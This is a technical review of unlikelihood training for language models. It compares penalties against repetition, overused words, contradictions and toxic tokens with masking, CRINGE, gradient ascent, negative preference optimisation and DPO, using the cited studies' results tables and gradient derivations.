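In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) extended the unlikelihood loss from Wikipedia articles to conversation. They also used it to reduce contradictions, using human labels to identify the negative examples. To reduce repetition, they fine-tuned a Transformer trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit comments, with two separate penalties on its own replies. The context-copy penalty applies to generated tokens in any n-gram that already appears in the conversation or in the background material given to the model. The label-repeat penalty applies to tokens in any n-gram that has already appeared in the same reply.

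They measured quality by perplexity and by F1, a score between 0 and 1 for the overlap in words between the model's reply and the human one. One of their datasets was Wizard of Wikipedia, where the speaker can draw on encyclopedia passages. With greedy decoding, they found:

| Penalty | Perplexity | F1 | Copied from context | Repeated within reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | .368 | 44.1% | 1.4% |
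| Context-copy | 8.8 | .346 | 22.9% | 3.7% |
| Label-repeat | 8.3 | .371 | 42.6% | 0.1% |
| Both | 8.5 | .358 | 31.3% | 0.9% |
| Human text | – | – | 16.0% | 0.1% |

Each penalty reduced the fault it targeted but could make the other worse. Penalising copying more than doubled repetition within replies. With beam search, penalising repetition within replies raised copying from 58.2% to 64.5%.

The context-copy penalty also lowered F1. Some copying is correct in this dataset, because a good answer often restates a fact from the passage, and human speakers copied 16% of their n-grams. The penalty does not distinguish between useful and unnecessary copying.

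On ELI5, a dataset of long answers to questions from Reddit, the baseline's answers consisted largely of loops, with 61.7% repetition within replies against 1.0% for human answers. The label-repeat penalty cut this to 5.5% and raised F1, which measures overlap with human answers, from .130 to .183, while perplexity rose only from 21.0 to 21.4. The overlap probably increased because breaking a loop leaves most of the answer free for relevant text. In 150 trials, readers judging which response answered the question better also preferred the penalised model by a statistically significant margin.

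Li and colleagues varied α on ELI5 as well. Repetition fell smoothly as the weight increased, and only very high values raised perplexity noticeably.

### Overused words

A third penalty targets words that the model uses too often, even when it does not repeat a phrase. Every generated token is a candidate, but its penalty has an additional weight:

$$\beta(c)=p_{\text{model}}(c)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{model}}(c)}{p_{\text{human}}(c)}.$$

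Here $p_{\text{model}}(c)$ is the word's share of the model's recent output and $p_{\text{human}}(c)$ is its share of human text. The penalty applies only to words the model overuses. A word that makes up 2% of the output and 1% of human text has a weight of 0.02 × ln 2, or about 0.014. Because the weights are this small, Li and colleagues needed much larger values of α than in the Wikipedia experiments, and tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.

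They tested this penalty on ConvAI2, a set of conversations between speakers with assigned personalities. They sorted the vocabulary by frequency and split it into four classes that make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of human usage.

| Method | Perplexity | F1 | Frequent | Medium | Rare | Rarest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | – | – | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Likelihood only, no sampling | 11.4 | .199 | 49.1% | 28.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% |
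| Penalty, α = 1 | 11.4 | .200 | 48.3% | 28.9% | 16.3% | 6.3% |
| Penalty, α = 10 | 11.9 | .201 | 45.9% | 32.8% | 15.4% | 5.8% |
| Penalty, α = 100 | 12.5 | .190 | 43.0% | 33.5% | 16.3% | 7.1% |
| Penalty, α = 1,000 | 14.4 | .174 | 39.9% | 33.9% | 18.8% | 7.3% |
| Likelihood only, nucleus sampling at 0.5 | 11.4 | .160 | 42.5% | 32.2% | 18.0% | 7.2% |
| Likelihood only, full sampling | 11.4 | .141 | 39.4% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 10.1% |

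At α = 1,000, the model's use of the most frequent words fell to the human level, but its use of the rarest words hardly rose. Most of the difference went to words of medium frequency, which the model now used too much. This fits the gradient, which raises the remaining tokens in proportion to the probabilities they already have, so penalising common words does little for rare ones.

People who compared whole conversations preferred the models with α = 10 and α = 100 to the baseline. They showed no significant preference over the baseline for the model with α = 1, which had changed very little, or the one with α = 1,000, which had the word frequencies closest to human ones but the worst perplexity and F1. All the models used beam search with a ban on repeated three-word sequences, so the preferences probably had little to do with loops.

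### Is the model at fault, or the decoding?

When Li and colleagues drew every token at random according to the likelihood-trained model's own probabilities, the four classes came out within 0.6 percentage points of their human shares (last row of the table above). Averaged over a conversation, the model therefore gave common words about the right amount of probability. They became too frequent because greedy decoding and beam search favour the most probable options, which tend to include common words. For common words, this casts doubt on Welleck and colleagues' argument that a likelihood-trained model assigns too much probability to repeats and common words, and that sampling only hides the problem.

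This result describes averages, and a model can match the overall word frequencies while choosing the wrong word each time. Full sampling had the lowest F1 in the table. The penalty lets a decoder keep choosing highly probable words without overusing the common ones. At α = 100, F1 was .190, compared with .160 for nucleus sampling with a similar share of common words.

A penalty that suits greedy decoding can be too strong for sampling. With nucleus sampling at 0.9, the likelihood-trained model in the Wikipedia experiment repeated 1.5% of its four-word sequences, already close to the 0.6% in human text. The sequence-level penalty cut this to 0.03%, far below the human rate. It also raised the number of distinct words from 26,900 to 34,700, further above the 19,800 in human text. At a nucleus setting of 0.3, which behaves much more like greedy decoding, the penalty was useful again and cut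 repetition from 27.3% to 0.3%.

### Rival training methods

Implicit unlikelihood training, introduced by Lagutin and colleagues, adds reinforcement learning to the unlikelihood loss. The model continues a prompt with greedy decoding and receives a reward equal to one minus its share of repeated four-token sequences. The update makes every token in the continuation more probable if the reward is above the batch average, and less probable if it is below. This method doesn't require anyone to specify which tokens caused the repetition, so it could in principle also reduce toxicity, with a reward based on a separate classifier's score.

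For the small GPT-2 under greedy decoding, plain sequence-level unlikelihood left 5.6% repetition, while the combination left 0.5% to 0.9% with similar perplexity. On GPT-2 medium, the rates were 2.4% for plain unlikelihood and 1.1% to 1.3% for the combination. These gains largely vanished with sampling; under nucleus sampling at 0.9, both methods had repetition rates of about 0.6% to 0.7% on the small model. Lagutin and colleagues also tried giving each token its own reward, a more precise approach in principle, but a single reward for the whole text worked best.

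ScaleGrad, the method proposed in *Straight to the Gradient*, changes the probabilities used in the likelihood loss instead of adding a separate penalty. At each position, it multiplies the probability of every token that has not yet occurred by a constant γ below one, rescales all the probabilities to sum to one, and applies the likelihood loss to the result. If a new token and an old token both have a probability of 0.5 and γ is 0.2, the altered probabilities are 0.17 and 0.83. The gradient pushing up the correct token's logit, which would otherwise be 0.5, is then 0.83 if the new token is correct and 0.17 if the old one is.

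The method deliberately trains the model to overestimate the probability of new words. If training succeeds completely, the altered probabilities match the data, and the model's unaltered odds in favour of a new word are 1/γ times the odds in the data, or five times when γ is 0.2. Where a new word and a repeat are equally likely in the data, the model would then give the new word a probability of 0.83.

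On the Wikitext-103 test set, ScaleGrad raised perplexity moderately, to 14.2, about one point higher than likelihood training, and 14.3% of its three-word sequences were repeats. Token-level unlikelihood with α = 1 gave a perplexity of 16.1 and 29.1% repeats. ScaleGrad was better on both measures, but the comparison leaves out the sequence-level penalty, which was far more effective than the token-level one in Welleck and colleagues' experiments.

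Jiang and colleagues did include it. Their contrastive token loss, which acts only on the gaps between the candidates' logits and the correct token's, takes just the preceding 60 tokens as candidates. It counts a token once for each time it occurs there, so frequent repeats receive a larger penalty. They fine-tuned the small GPT-2 with each method and measured repetition under greedy decoding:

| Training | Perplexity, 512-token texts | Perplexity, 50-token texts | Repeated four-token sequences |
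|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 18.01 | 25.95 | 50.9% |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 18.93 | 26.63 | 33.9% |
| Token- and sequence-level unlikelihood | 18.88 | 27.41 | 14.4% |
| Contrastive token loss | 18.72 | 64.01 | 0.8% |
| Human text | – | – | 1.1% |

The reduction in repetition is impressive, but I would not take the gap between the last two methods at face value.

The unlikelihood model had less chance to learn. It produced masses of ungrammatical repeats at the learning rate Jiang and colleagues used for the other methods, so they trained it at a tenth of that rate. They also gave it 1,500 updates with the sequence-level penalty, in batches of four texts, while Welleck and colleagues had used 10,000 when they fine-tuned GPT-2 in small batches. Lagutin and colleagues got the same small model down to about 5.6% with unlikelihood, well below the 14.4% in this table. Even so, its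 sensitivity to the learning rate is a practical drawback, and the contrastive loss remained stable at a rate a hundred times higher than unlikelihood needed.

The contrastive loss also gave high perplexity on short texts. At 50 tokens its perplexity was 64, more than twice that of any unlikelihood model. Jiang and colleagues attribute the higher perplexity on short texts to the difference in length from the training texts, and point to sample continuations that read well. But the other methods were also tested on short texts, and none in the table had a perplexity above 28.

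Human judges preferred the contrastive model's text in 48% of comparisons and the unlikelihood model's in 43%, which is not a significant difference. They rated the unlikelihood model's text slightly higher for coherence. Jiang and colleagues had first removed every pair in which either text was highly repetitive, so the result suggests that the two methods produce about equally good text when neither repeats itself heavily. The contrastive model did so less often.

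### Less repetition, but not more variety

All of these scores measure repetition within a single text, so a model could score perfectly by giving every user the same well-written paragraph. Nguyen found something close to this after fine-tuning the small GPT-2 on the Harry Potter novels. With greedy decoding, one pass through the books with unlikelihood training reduced repeated four-token sequences from 58.4% to 0.4%. But the continuations of different prompts became more alike, and their average Self-BLEU, which measures overlap between texts on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.65 to 0.78. Whatever the prompt, the stories drifted towards the Ministry of Magic and getting back to Hogwarts.

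Longer training made the text worse. After four passes, a sample continuation turned into gibberish about halfway through, with strings such as "Curse Curse Patron-Blood", even though the model's repetition score was still only 1.1%. Nguyen used a learning rate of 0.001, a hundred times the rate at which Jiang and colleagues' unlikelihood model had already broken down, so a lower rate might have avoided this. Likelihood training at the same rate didn't produce gibberish in the samples Nguyen shows.

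Nguyen also tested whether the models assigned a higher probability to a sentence that follows from another than to one that contradicts it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The likelihood-trained model was right 61% of the time, and the unlikelihood models 58% after one pass and 54% after four. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles gave a similar drop, from 64% to 58% and 59%. The models scored almost the same on a second test, which involved identifying the right ending to a short story.

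Nguyen plotted quality against variety for many sampling settings and found that the likelihood and unlikelihood models fell along similar lines, with neither clearly better. Nguyen thought that if the two approaches perform equally well, sampling is the better choice because it needs no extra training.

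## Penalising labelled text: contradictions and high-risk content

A program can find a repeated phrase by matching strings of words, but it can't find a contradiction that way. If a chatbot writes "I do not like running" and later "I love running", the second sentence is fine on its own, so someone has to read the two together and label them inconsistent.

Unlikelihood training can use such labels directly. The training data then consist of good examples, $\mathcal D^+$, and bad examples, $\mathcal D^-$. Each pairs a context $x$, such as the conversation so far, with a reply $y$. The model receives likelihood training on the good replies, and every token of a bad reply becomes a negative candidate:

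$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D^+}\sum_t\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;-\;\alpha\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D^-}\sum_t\log\bigl(1-p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr).$$

There is only one candidate per position, so candidates can't push each other up as they can in the token-level penalty on repetition.

### Li and colleagues' experiment on contradictions

Li and colleagues took their labels from Dialogue NLI, a natural language inference dataset. It labels pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences come from Persona-Chat, a set of conversations between speakers with assigned personalities. Crowdworkers reduced sentences to three-part relations, roughly of the form "I, dislike, running", and the labels were inferred by comparing these relations.

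Li and colleagues turned each pair of sentences into a context and a reply. They used consistent and unrelated ("neutral") pairs as good examples and contradictory pairs as bad ones. They divided the consistent pairs into those that had appeared together in a real conversation and those matched only through their relations. The second group is noisier. The training set had about 310,000 good pairs and 110,000 bad ones.

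They then measured the perplexity of replies in a test set. They also gave the model one acceptable and one contradictory reply to the same sentence and counted how often the acceptable one had the lower perplexity.

| Type of reply | Perplexity, likelihood only | Perplexity, with penalty | Preferred to contradiction, likelihood only | Preferred to contradiction, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
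| Consistent, from one conversation | 8.5 | 9.1 | 72% | 96% |
| Consistent, matched by relation | 17.5 | 26.6 | 41% | 85% |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 | 18% | 78% |
| Contradictory | 12.5 | 248.9 | – | – |

Contradictions were easier for the likelihood-trained model to predict than most acceptable replies. Li and colleagues think this is because a contradiction tends to reuse the words of the sentence it contradicts.

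The penalised model's predictions depended on what the speaker had already said. After a speaker had said that they did not like running, the model gave "I despise running" a perplexity of 9.4 and "I love running" 226.9. When the speaker had said that they did like running, the figures were 247.1 and 3.1. Li and colleagues picked these examples, but simply avoiding "love" or "despise" in every context could not produce this reversal.

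On ordinary ConvAI2 conversations, perplexity rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. The table shows a larger side effect, with all three kinds of acceptable reply becoming less probable even though the training data included such replies as good examples. The perplexity of replies matched by relation rose by half.

This drawback did not appear when the context was a whole conversation. The perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5, while it fell from 23.3 to 21.5 for consistent replies matched by relation and from 45.1 to 40.3 for neutral replies. The model ranked the neutral reply above a contradiction 69.8% of the time, up from 36.8%, and the consistent reply above a contradiction 89.0% of the time, up from 66.5%.

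The baseline had trained on Reddit and ConvAI2 but not on the Dialogue NLI pairs, which weakens the comparison. The penalised model also benefited from likelihood training on hundreds of thousands of consistent replies. The twentyfold rise in the perplexity of contradictions probably required the penalty, but some of the improvement in preference may have come from this extra training. The experiment also scored replies supplied by the dataset, so it didn't measure how often the model would contradict itself when writing its own.

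### Do the models contradict themselves less?

Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022), in *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*, tested generated replies. They fine-tuned Blender, a chatbot with 3 billion parameters, with α at 0 (the missing baseline), 1 and 10, keeping all other settings the same. The test questions had known answers. For example, if the chatbot's previous turn placed it in North Carolina, it should answer yes to "Are you in North Carolina?" and no to "Aren't you in South Carolina?" Beam search produced ten candidate replies to each question, and a classifier labelled each reply yes or no.

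Sato and colleagues reported how many questions had at least one consistent candidate, and the average share of consistent candidates for those questions. Multiplying the two gives the overall share in the first two columns.

| α | Consistent replies, should confirm | Consistent replies, should deny | All ten contradict, should confirm | All ten contradict, should deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 76% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
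| 1 | 87% | 84% | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 88% | 91% | 9.0% | 6.3% |

With likelihood training alone, the model leaned towards "no" whatever the question. The penalty largely corrected this, which is better evidence for the penalty than Li and colleagues' comparison. But the ten candidates also became more consistent with one another, including when they were wrong. Filtering out contradictory candidates afterwards can't help when all ten contradict the conversation.

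*The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used unlikelihood training as a baseline on two sets of replies, one labelled for toxicity and one for contradictions. The starting model was a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, and classifiers judged its replies. Unlikelihood training raised the share of safe replies to toxic prompts from 59.4% to 86.7%, and the share of replies without contradictions from 79.3% to 92.3%. The overlap with human replies in ordinary conversation did not fall in either case.

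The paper's own method, CRINGE, did better. For each token of a bad reply, it draws an alternative from the model's top predictions and trains the model to score the bad token below it. After one round of training, 94.5% of replies were safe and 95.3% were free of contradictions. A second round added the model's own replies, labelled by a classifier, to the training data and raised these figures to 99.9% and 96.5%. The 99.9% is somewhat inflated because the same classifier labelled the training replies and scored the test, although a separate toxicity scorer also favoured CRINGE.

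Labelled contradictions may differ from those models produce. For *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024) collected over 10,000 contradictory replies from eight chatbots. In samples of 50 per chatbot, seven of the eight had at least four replies that contradicted themselves, such as a claim to have visited a place in a country the speaker had never been to. None of 200 human-written contradictions were of this kind. A detector trained on human-written contradictions classified 95% of human-written test replies correctly, but only 54% to 66% of the chatbots' replies, where guessing would score 50%. Training on other chatbots' contradictions raised accuracy on chatbot replies to between 69% and 80%.

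That experiment was about detectors, not unlikelihood training. Still, Li and colleagues made their bad examples by pairing sentences from human conversations, so their penalty may have missed some contradictions a chatbot would write.

### Which words are to blame?

A label on a whole reply doesn't identify which words make it bad. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a speaker has worked in real estate for 12 years but then says "fifteen years" in a 17-word sentence. Only "fifteen" is wrong, but the penalty applies to every token in the sentence.

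The harmless tokens often receive the larger penalties. Suppose a news story reports that profits rose in Europe, and a bad summary reads "Profits rose in Asia". Treat each word as one token, with these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Token-wise penalty | Push on its logit | Push from a whole-statement penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.90 | −0.05 |
| rose | 0.8 | 1.61 | −0.80 | −0.10 |
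| in | 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.90 | −0.05 |
| Asia (wrong) | 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.50 | −0.24 |

The token-wise penalty is about 6.9. The three harmless tokens account for 90% of it and receive 84% of the total push, because −log(1 − *p*) is largest for the tokens the model is most confident about. These are often routine words that would also be correct in a true sentence.

One could instead penalise the probability of the whole statement, $P = 0.9\times0.8\times0.9\times0.5 = 0.324$. The penalty, $-\log(1-P)$, is then only about 0.39. Its push on the logit of each token is

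$$-\frac{P}{1-P}\,(1-p_t),$$

which is strongest where the model is least certain. More than half of the total now falls on "Asia".

That is partly luck. If the model had given "Asia" a high probability and "Profits" a low one, the whole-statement penalty would have fallen mainly on "Profits". The whole-statement penalty also shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. A passage of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.00003, so a penalty on the whole passage would barely change the model. The token-wise penalty on the same passage would be 230.

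Good examples can repair some of the damage, since they contain the same routine words. But when α = 1, it takes nine good occurrences of a token with a probability of 0.9 to cancel one bad occurrence in the same context. CRINGE doesn't remove this problem either. If the alternative to a harmless token at 0.9 has a probability of 0.05, CRINGE pushes the harmless token's logit down by 0.95 before weighting.

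### Narrower labels and token weights

The direct remedy is to give each token in a bad example its own weight $w_t$, so that the penalty becomes $-\sum_t w_t\log(1-p_t)$. If an annotator marks "Asia" as the error, that token gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0, so the whole penalty of 0.69 falls on "Asia". Researchers working on unfaithful summaries have used span labels in this way. However, annotation is expensive, and some errors have no obvious location, since a reply can mislead by leaving something out.

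Sometimes the way the data are built determines which word to penalise. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021) trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on pairs of sentences in which the first gives context for the second. The penalty applied to a single word that would make the second sentence contradict the first. In a matching set of examples, the second sentence was a copy of the first, and a different loss kept the model's predictions for the missing word close to those of the original BERT. These examples should stop the model from learning to avoid the word in every context.

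Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, calculate token weights without human labels. Their model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and a frozen copy computes the probability of each token in that solution twice. The first time, the copy sees only the problem. The second time, it also sees an instruction to reason badly, for instance as a "careless reasoner". The weight, or gate, is the increase in probability:

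$$G_t=\max\bigl(0,\;p_{\text{careless}}(y_t)-p_{\text{normal}}(y_t)\bigr).$$

A comma with a probability of 0.95 in both cases has a weight of zero. A premature "therefore" whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6 has a weight of 0.3.

They also replace −log(1 − *p*) with 1/(2 − *p*), which can't exceed 1. Before weighting by the gate, its gradient with respect to a token's logit has size $p(1-p)/(2-p)^2$. This peaks at 0.125 when *p* is two-thirds and falls to 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, where the ordinary penalty's gradient would be 0.99. The change protects punctuation and other routine tokens that get through the gate, but it equally protects any error the model makes with near certainty.

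With this method, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters gained an average of 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 percentage points, respectively, on seven mathematics benchmarks. The gains on the two larger models are substantial, but the gate's contribution is less clear. When Pei and colleagues removed a term that keeps the model close to its original version, training became unstable. They did not report a similar test without the gate.

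The gate also seems less selective than intended. Pei and colleagues divided tokens into those that carry the reasoning and those that only reflect style, and found that the gate gave style tokens 2.6 to 3.5 times as much weight as reasoning tokens on average. Two other weighting methods had worse ratios, 3.9 and 5.4, but a gate that isolated flawed reasoning should have a ratio below one. The method also still performed competitively when they replaced the instruction to reason badly with irrelevant Wikipedia articles. The gate may pick out tokens that are sensitive to any disturbance in the prompt, rather than reasoning errors in particular.

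### Masking the loss instead

A developer could also mask the loss on the bad tokens, which means leaving them in the training text but not training the model to predict them. The model still receives them as context when it predicts the harmless text that follows.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) compared masking with the unlikelihood loss in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They wanted a model that recognises toxic language without producing it, and they call the general approach SLUNG. They took OLMo 1B, an open model whose pretraining data had already been filtered for toxicity, and continued its pretraining on about 4 billion tokens. Around 5% of these came from Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter.

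A classifier scored each Reddit sentence, and its scores divided the text into 97 million non-toxic tokens, 81 million possibly toxic ones and 34 million definitely toxic ones. The masked version applied no loss to the possibly or definitely toxic tokens. The unlikelihood version penalised only the definitely toxic tokens and used ordinary likelihood training on the possibly toxic ones, because penalising those as well had slightly worsened the model. The two versions therefore differ in which tokens they target as well as in the loss they use.

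Wang and colleagues measured generation by having each model continue 2,000 prompts and automatically scoring the toxicity of the continuations. To measure recognition, they trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activations to separate toxic comments from harmless ones.

The original OLMo produced the least toxic text but was the worst at recognising toxicity. Likelihood training on all the Reddit text improved recognition but made the model's output much more toxic. Training only on the non-toxic Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the benefit seems to come from training on toxic text, not from Reddit's general style. Both SLUNG versions recognised toxicity better than the model trained to predict all the Reddit text, and generated far less of it. Neither version beat the other on both measures. The same pattern held after Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the models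 to follow instructions.

The unlikelihood version predicted harmless text of the same kind less well. Its perplexity on non-toxic Reddit documents was 17.9, compared with 17.1 for masking and 17.4 for likelihood training on everything. On the original pretraining data, all the methods were within 0.01 of each other. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty shifts the model away from Reddit-like writing in general, as one would expect if much of the penalty applies to ordinary words in toxic sentences.

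Masking also worked better with larger amounts of toxic text. In shorter runs with 20 million to 320 million toxic Reddit tokens, recognition kept improving under masking, and toxic output rose much less than under likelihood training. The unlikelihood version was competitive only at the lower amounts. Each of these results comes from a single run.

In a second experiment, the unlikelihood loss had a small advantage. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on facts about fictitious authors, treating the authors' names as the risky tokens. They wanted the model to answer questions about an author without writing any of the names, to simulate learning from copyrighted text without reproducing it. GPT-4o judged the answers.

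| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Likelihood on everything | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Names penalised | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The penalty suppressed names slightly better than masking did, and the differences in correctness between the two were within the variation between runs. Both methods reduced accuracy somewhat compared with ordinary training.

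Masking removed the names even though the untrained model often copied them from the question. It probably worked because likelihood training on any other word also pushes the names' logits down. Masked names never get the upward push that would balance this, so training can only make them less likely. Names are an easy case, however, because a name is risky wherever it appears. A contradiction is made mostly of ordinary words that the model must keep using, and masking would give it no direct signal to avoid that particular combination.

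Label errors do less harm under masking than under the unlikelihood loss. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a harmless token to which the language model assigns a probability of 0.9. Masking only removes an upward push of 0.1, while the unlikelihood loss removes that push and adds a downward one of 0.9α. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that a method without a penalty can tolerate noisy labels, given enough pretraining compute. They filtered medical tokens out of pretraining data to remove a model's medical abilities, and this did less harm to other abilities than removing whole documents. Wang and colleagues had nearly the opposite goal, since they wanted the model to keep learning from the risky material.

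Leaving masked tokens readable helps when they are toxic, because the model can use them as context for learning to recognise toxicity, but not when they are corrupted. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) gives the example of a wrongly inserted "lead". Masking stops the model from learning to predict "lead", but the model still relies on it when predicting the words that follow. Masking failed against this kind of corruption, whereas marking the word as unreliable for later predictions helped, even though the model was still trained to predict it.

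*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used masking for a third purpose, to let a model respond to an invented marker word without learning to write it. The marker appeared throughout the training text. After fine-tuning on risky advice, this model behaved markedly more safely than an otherwise identical one trained without the mask. The paper describes the reasons as poorly understood.

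## How the penalty differs from gradient ascent and preference losses

The simplest alternative to the unlikelihood loss is gradient ascent, which trains on unwanted text with the sign of the likelihood loss reversed. The negative training of He and Glass worked this way, and many methods for unlearning (removing particular facts or passages from a trained model) build on it. For one unwanted token with probability $p$, training minimises $\log p$, so the loss falls as the token becomes less probable.

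### The odds relation

The gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the model's weights is $\nabla p/p$. The gradient of the unlikelihood loss is $\nabla p/(1-p)$, as *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* also writes it. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{UL}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{GA}}.$$

For one token in one context, the unlikelihood gradient equals the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by the token's odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), when α = 1. Both losses therefore move every weight in the same direction and differ only in step size. Both lower the token's own logit, gradient ascent with a gradient of size 1 − *p* and unlikelihood with one of size *p*.

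| Probability of the token | Push from gradient ascent | Push from unlikelihood | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.90 | 9 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens whose probability *p* is already near zero. Its loss also has no lower bound, since every tenfold cut in *p* lowers the loss by another 2.3. The unlikelihood loss falls by only 0.009 when *p* drops from 0.01 to 0.001.

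Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, the unwanted one starts with a probability of 0.5, and each step changes each logit by a twentieth of its gradient. After 100 steps, gradient ascent lowers the unwanted token's probability to about 0.0001, and unlikelihood lowers it to 0.10. After 1,000 steps, the probabilities are about 10⁻⁴³ and 0.01. No user could notice the difference between 0.0001 and 10⁻⁴³, but gradient ascent had to keep changing the weights to produce it, and other text depends on those weights.

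Unlikelihood slows down as a token's probability falls. In this example, it takes 900 steps to lower the probability from 0.10 to 0.01, and would take another 9,000 to reach 0.001. The probability of a damaging token that starts at 0.01 hardly changes. Raising α speeds this up, but it increases the penalty's effect on high-probability tokens by the same factor.

Over a whole sentence, the gradients of the two losses no longer point in the same direction, because each token has its own odds. In the bad summary "Profits rose in Asia", where the words had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, gradient ascent initially puts 56% of its push on "Asia", the only wrong word, while unlikelihood puts 16% there. Gradient ascent is therefore better targeted at first, but its push on "Profits", "rose" and "in" grows as they become less probable, while the unlikelihood push on them shrinks.

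### Collapse, and negative preference optimisation

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed what happens to a model when gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability of unwanted text. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. Under gradient ascent, forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, the model's general usefulness dropped to zero, and its answers turned into gibberish. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, forgetting was best at the sixth update. Mixing in likelihood training on the other authors did not prevent the decline.

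Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares the model's probability for an unwanted answer, $\pi(y)$, with the probability that the original model gave it, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

$$W=\frac{2\,\pi(y)^\beta}{\pi(y)^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^\beta}.$$

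At the start the two probabilities are equal and $W=1$, so NPO begins as gradient ascent. The weight then shrinks as the answer becomes rarer than it used to be. For an answer of one token, with β = 1, the downward forces on its logit are:

| Original probability | Current probability | Gradient ascent | NPO | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
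| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

NPO can therefore suppress text that was already rare, which unlikelihood barely affects, and it still stops lowering the probability eventually. The parameter β controls how soon it stops. If each token in a 100-token answer falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the probability of the whole answer falls by a factor of about 130,000. The weight is then practically zero with β = 1, but still 0.47 with β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

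For a simple logistic classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Unlikelihood's movement also grows logarithmically in the two-token example, so it should avoid the faster drift of gradient ascent. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test unlikelihood, and Nguyen's model produced gibberish after four passes, which shows that a penalty that fades can still ruin a model's output when the learning rate is high.

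Zhang and colleagues counted forgetting on TOFU as successful if a statistical test could not distinguish the model's behaviour from that of one trained without the forgotten authors. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with likelihood training on the remaining authors passed while keeping most of the model's usefulness. When asked about a forgotten author, this model wrote fluent sentences with the wrong details. That is a success for unlearning, since a model that had never seen the author might do the same, but it would be a failure for anyone trying to reduce hallucination. Like unlikelihood, NPO contains no information about what the model should write instead.

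### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) supplies that information through pairs. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gradient amounts to likelihood training on the preferred answer plus gradient ascent on the rejected one, with a common weight that shrinks as the gap between them widens. Unlikelihood training can use good and bad examples that have nothing to do with each other, so its data are easier to collect.

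But pairs help locate the error. Take "Profits rose in Europe" as the preferred summary and "Profits rose in Asia" as the rejected one. The first three words have the same probabilities in both, so they cancel, and DPO acts only on "Europe" and "Asia". Unlikelihood has no cancellation, so it lowers a shared word's probability whenever that probability exceeds 1/(1 + α). *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* gives strong downward pressure on the probabilities of shared words as one reason unlikelihood can damage a model's language.

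The same paper compared the two losses directly, along with a third called ExMATE. For a single token, ExMATE penalises *p*, so the gradient with respect to the token's logit is *p*(1 − *p*), which shrinks as *p* approaches 0 or 1. One test used CausalDialogue, where the good and bad examples contain the same reply and only the preceding conversation differs slightly. The terms for the good and bad examples therefore almost cancel in DPO, which failed to learn the distinction and had high perplexity. Unlikelihood widened the gap between good and bad examples, but its perplexity was worse than with plain likelihood training. ExMATE improved on likelihood training in both the gap and perplexity.

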